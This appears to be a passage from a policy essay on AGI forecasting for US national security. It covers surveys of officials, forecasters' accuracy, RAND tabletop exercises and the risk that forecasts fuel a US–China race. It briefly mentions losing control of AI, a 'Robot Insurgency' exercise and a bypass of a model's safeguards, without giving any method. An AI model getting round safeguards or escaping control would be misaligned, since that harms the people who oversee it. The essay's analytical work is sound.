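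The Future of Life Institute paid for the survey and was a partner in the project. It campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and is behind a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. IST says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and it published answers that would not help such a campaign, including complaints that AGI is a useless idea for policy. A sponsor can have more influence over a survey's questions than over its conclusions. Asking people for the odds of losing control invites them to treat it as a serious possibility, although they can still give low odds.

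Tkeshelashvili and colleagues observe that the survey's AGI dates are close to those of professional forecasters. The two sets of dates are not independent, because people who work on AI policy read the forecasts. The survey is good evidence that American officials who deal with AI now commonly expect AGI in the early 2030s, but it adds little to the evidence that they are right.

### The forecasters' record

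Forecasters' past predictions help show whether they deserve trust. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to predict developments in AI, climate, disease and nuclear weapons. By 2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Some of the questions were about AI's results on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and whether it would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of these questions an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts had given them 24.6 percent.

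The writer Benjamin Todd checked a later set of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concluded that over 18 months, superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18.

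| Forecast | Who made it | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | Todd, 2025 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
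| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd writes about AGI for a living and chose which forecasts to discuss, but he includes his own failures, such as giving AI a 7 percent chance of solving a famous mathematical problem by the end of 2027. He traces many of his errors to early 2025, when it was unclear whether the faster progress of 2024 would last. He often forecast progress somewhere between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also treated test scores as if they rose by a fixed number of points. When progress is exponential, going from 10 to 20 percent takes about as long as going from 2 to 4, so a forecast that adds two points at a time soon falls far behind.

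Forecasts over a single year have been much closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median predictions with results. Forecasters expected 40 percent on FrontierMath, and the best model scored 40.7. The exception was Cybench, a hacking test, for which the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar underestimate in biology. Most of the experts it consulted thought AI would not reach one critical threshold for epidemic risk until 2030, but AI had already reached it in early 2025. Two of the clearest underestimates concerned abilities that security agencies care about most.

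Some forecasters instead overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025, imagined AI taking over coding and then advancing to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, a review by its creators, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. That is still one of the better forecasting records, although many readers had thought the forecasters wildly alarmist.

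Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now. The evidence so far suggests that people underestimate how quickly AI will pass tests, but not how quickly it will change the world outside them. In Active Site's laboratory trial, people expected AI to help novices far more than it did.

### Why the next forecast may not be too low

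The misses in this record are not separate pieces of evidence, which is one reason for planners to be cautious about moving every expected date forward by a few years. If the four AI results in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a one-in-32,000 chance of all four happening. But the same improvement in language models lay behind all of them. If they always occurred together, the chance could have been as high as 2.3 percent, the probability superforecasters gave to the least likely one. The forecasts were still badly wrong, but the four results should be counted as closer to one surprise than four.

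Scoring forecasts early also exaggerates how often they are too slow. If everyone expects eleven milestones in 2030 and they arrive one a year from 2025 to 2035, the forecasts are right on average. But at the end of 2026, only two have arrived, both years early, and the five that will arrive late cannot yet be scored. This bias affects open-ended questions, such as when AI will solve a famous mathematical problem, but it does not explain poor forecasts of a test score on a fixed date.

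Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Todd had corrected both of his main errors by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate. Once forecasters have adjusted, their old bias is a poor guide to their new one, and they may overcorrect. In February 2026, the *AI 2027* forecasters calculated that if progress continued at 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, the advance to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and they expected progress to slow somewhat further. By 10 November, they had moved their dates earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that they all now expected AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed down.

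The change depended heavily on METR's rough estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. Lifland and colleagues were right to take new evidence seriously, but a government cannot redesign a ten-year programme whenever one uncertain number changes.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no relation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks to humanity. Accurate forecasters included both optimists and pessimists, so identifying them does not show whose fears to adopt. Experts also disagree with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the rest.

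In the tournament, the median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly. The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so experts do not underestimate every new technology. They expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did.

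AI may soon make forecasting cheaper. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Officials more often need conditional forecasts, such as whether China would race harder if Washington tightened chip controls. How well AI does on these is still an open question, and the answers are hard to check because only one branch of a conditional question comes true.

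### Rehearsing a crisis

Players in a crisis exercise work out what officials would do if a forecast came true. RAND developed a method called "The Day After" to study nuclear proliferation. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes how it used the method in 1995 to explore attacks on information systems in an imagined war between Iran and the United States around the year 2000. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now applies the method to AGI and has run hundreds of these simulations, with policymakers, industry leaders and academics among the players.

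The participants play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the group of senior officials that advises the president. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the meeting. The players face a crisis, receive options from their staffs, and must recommend what the president should do.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called "Two Moonshots". It begins with intelligence reports that China's Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says its model has reached what the company considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

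Players first had to decide whether to believe any of this, since China's deadline depended on major assumptions about what was technically possible and the company had an obvious interest in its own claim. They then disagreed about what would happen if China built AGI first. Those who thought the first country to do so would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, even if it made a crisis with China more dangerous and meant bypassing normal government procedures. Others worried more about the technology itself and were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

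The exercise is useful because it showed that players with the same reports gave different advice depending on whether they believed a lead in AGI would last, which is premise 4 of the trajectory argument. The exercise could not establish who was right, but it did show that the players would want a way to assess a claim of AGI quickly and would not have one. Respondents to the IST survey made much the same complaint. Some of the agreement may reflect overlap between the two groups, since both drew on Washington's AI policy community.

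The scenario also assumes that China races, that AGI arrives at an identifiable moment, and that a year is enough to matter. In terms of Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds, the players start in one where superintelligence may be close and China is racing, and they have to guess whether copying is hard. Six runs can show how officials might behave under these assumptions, but more runs would not make the assumptions more likely to be true.

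Girven, a RAND researcher, argues that staging such crises adds "structured feedback" to a policy field that is still largely speculative. However, the feedback comes from the players rather than the technology, so the exercise will not teach them how a model fails if none of them already understands it.

Varying the scenario helps because lessons that recur across different crises depend less on any one forecast. The series also includes "Cyber Surprise" and "Robot Insurgency", which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025, *Infinite Potential*) ran four times. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026, *Infinite Potential*) held ten exercises with 119 people about a pandemic that begins when someone accidentally releases a virus designed by AI. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*) had senior officials in Germany, the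 Netherlands and France play cabinet ministers.

A 2022 White House exercise on AI rested on the hidden assumption that Washington would keep its own export controls. Jake Sullivan organised the exercise in the Situation Room to examine how an AI arms race between the United States and China might unfold, from trade disputes to war and perhaps AGI. The results are classified. In January 2026, an interviewer asked him whether any scenario had let private companies' interests prevail over the government's. According to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, he replied that the planners had not considered a rollback of the controls, and called this perhaps "a failure of imagination".

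His assumption was reasonable, since Trump's first administration had also restricted technology sales to China. But officials had considered a wide range of Chinese actions while assuming that American policy would stay the same. A country's own politics may be as hard to predict as its rival's technology, and an official may find it awkward to write a scenario in which the next president reverses the current one's policies.

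### Forecasts that help to cause a race

Predictions and exercises can change the future they describe. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (2025), written a week after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, Leicht objected to the growing habit of treating a military takeover of AI as inevitable. He uses "securitisation" to mean moving decisions about a technology from civilian and commercial hands to the national-security establishment. He argues that once everyone expects this shift, researchers and officials no longer ask whether it should happen, only how. In his account, they then redirect money and policy to prepare for it, which makes it more likely.

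Leicht thought the evidence at the time pointed away from a government takeover of AI development. Defence contracts for AI were tiny, and when President Trump announced a $500 billion computing project for OpenAI, he spoke mostly about civilian benefits. Chinese authorities seemed to treat AI companies more like carmakers than arms manufacturers. Consumer demand was already paying for rapid progress, so the US government had less reason to take over than it had with the atomic bomb.

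He also asked who gains from the prediction. Established AI companies could use close ties with the government to keep out competitors. Defence contractors could win long-term contracts. Safety advocates could get a hearing from Republicans who would never regulate an ordinary consumer product. The Future of Life Institute's support for the IST survey fits that last description, though this support does not make the respondents' answers less sincere.

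A false forecast can partly come true. Suppose a country's chance of racing is 0.2 plus half the chance it assigns to its rival racing. If both countries have accurate beliefs, each will race with a probability of 0.4, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. If experts instead persuade both governments that the chance is 0.8, each will race with a probability of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. The forecast was too high, but it became more accurate by raising the real chance from 0.4 to 0.6. Nobody has measured how strongly real governments respond, and the effect nearly disappears if they respond weakly. Still, the missile gap suggests that a mistaken forecast can at least add to an arms build-up.

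Leicht also objects to the consequences of treating AI as a security matter. Secrecy would make it harder for outside experts to challenge official claims. Military control would be difficult to reverse, and could drive out private investment and encourage both countries to cut corners on safety. Rivals who expected one country to monopolise advanced AI might attack first to prevent it.

Much of what he warned about has since happened. A frontier model has helped to plan strikes in a war, and the Commerce Department has ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. These events alone do not show that the prophecy was self-fulfilling, because they would look the same if the prediction had simply been accurate. Their timing helps a little to distinguish the two explanations. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, declared that "the risks of not moving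 fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Anthropic did not announce Mythos until three months later, so the Pentagon was probably acting largely on the expectation of a race. The Commerce Department's June order fits his account less well, because it came after the government had learned of a way around a model's safeguards.

The counterargument is that governments that avoid the subject will be unprepared if the forecast is right. Mitre and Predd make this case for AGI. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) makes it for new technology in general, warning that once a technology is in use, it may be too late to shape how people apply it. Leicht partly agrees. He grants that some level of capability would make government intervention nearly unavoidable, and he thinks it is reasonable to support securitisation as long as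 people argue for it openly.

Keeping quiet about forecasts would also not remove the danger of a race, which forecasts might worsen. In the example, each country might race whatever it believes about the other, and both can read the same test results. Open discussion might even make them less likely to race if it persuades governments that they could lose control of what they build. RAND researchers who studied the race towards AGI want countries to coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the risks, which is hard to acquire without discussion.

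The wording of an official forecast therefore matters, as does the proposed response. Saying that "China will have AGI in 12 months" encourages a race, while giving a range of dates with the evidence for each leaves room for other responses. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) gathered members of Congress and outside experts to look for "no regrets" measures, which would be worth taking even if AGI came late or never. Frelinger and Mueller likewise distinguish preparing for AGI from trying to win a race to it. The players in "Two Moonshots" wanted a government team able to check a company's claim to have built AGI. Such a team would be useful whether the claim came next year or in 2040, and China would have little reason to fear it.
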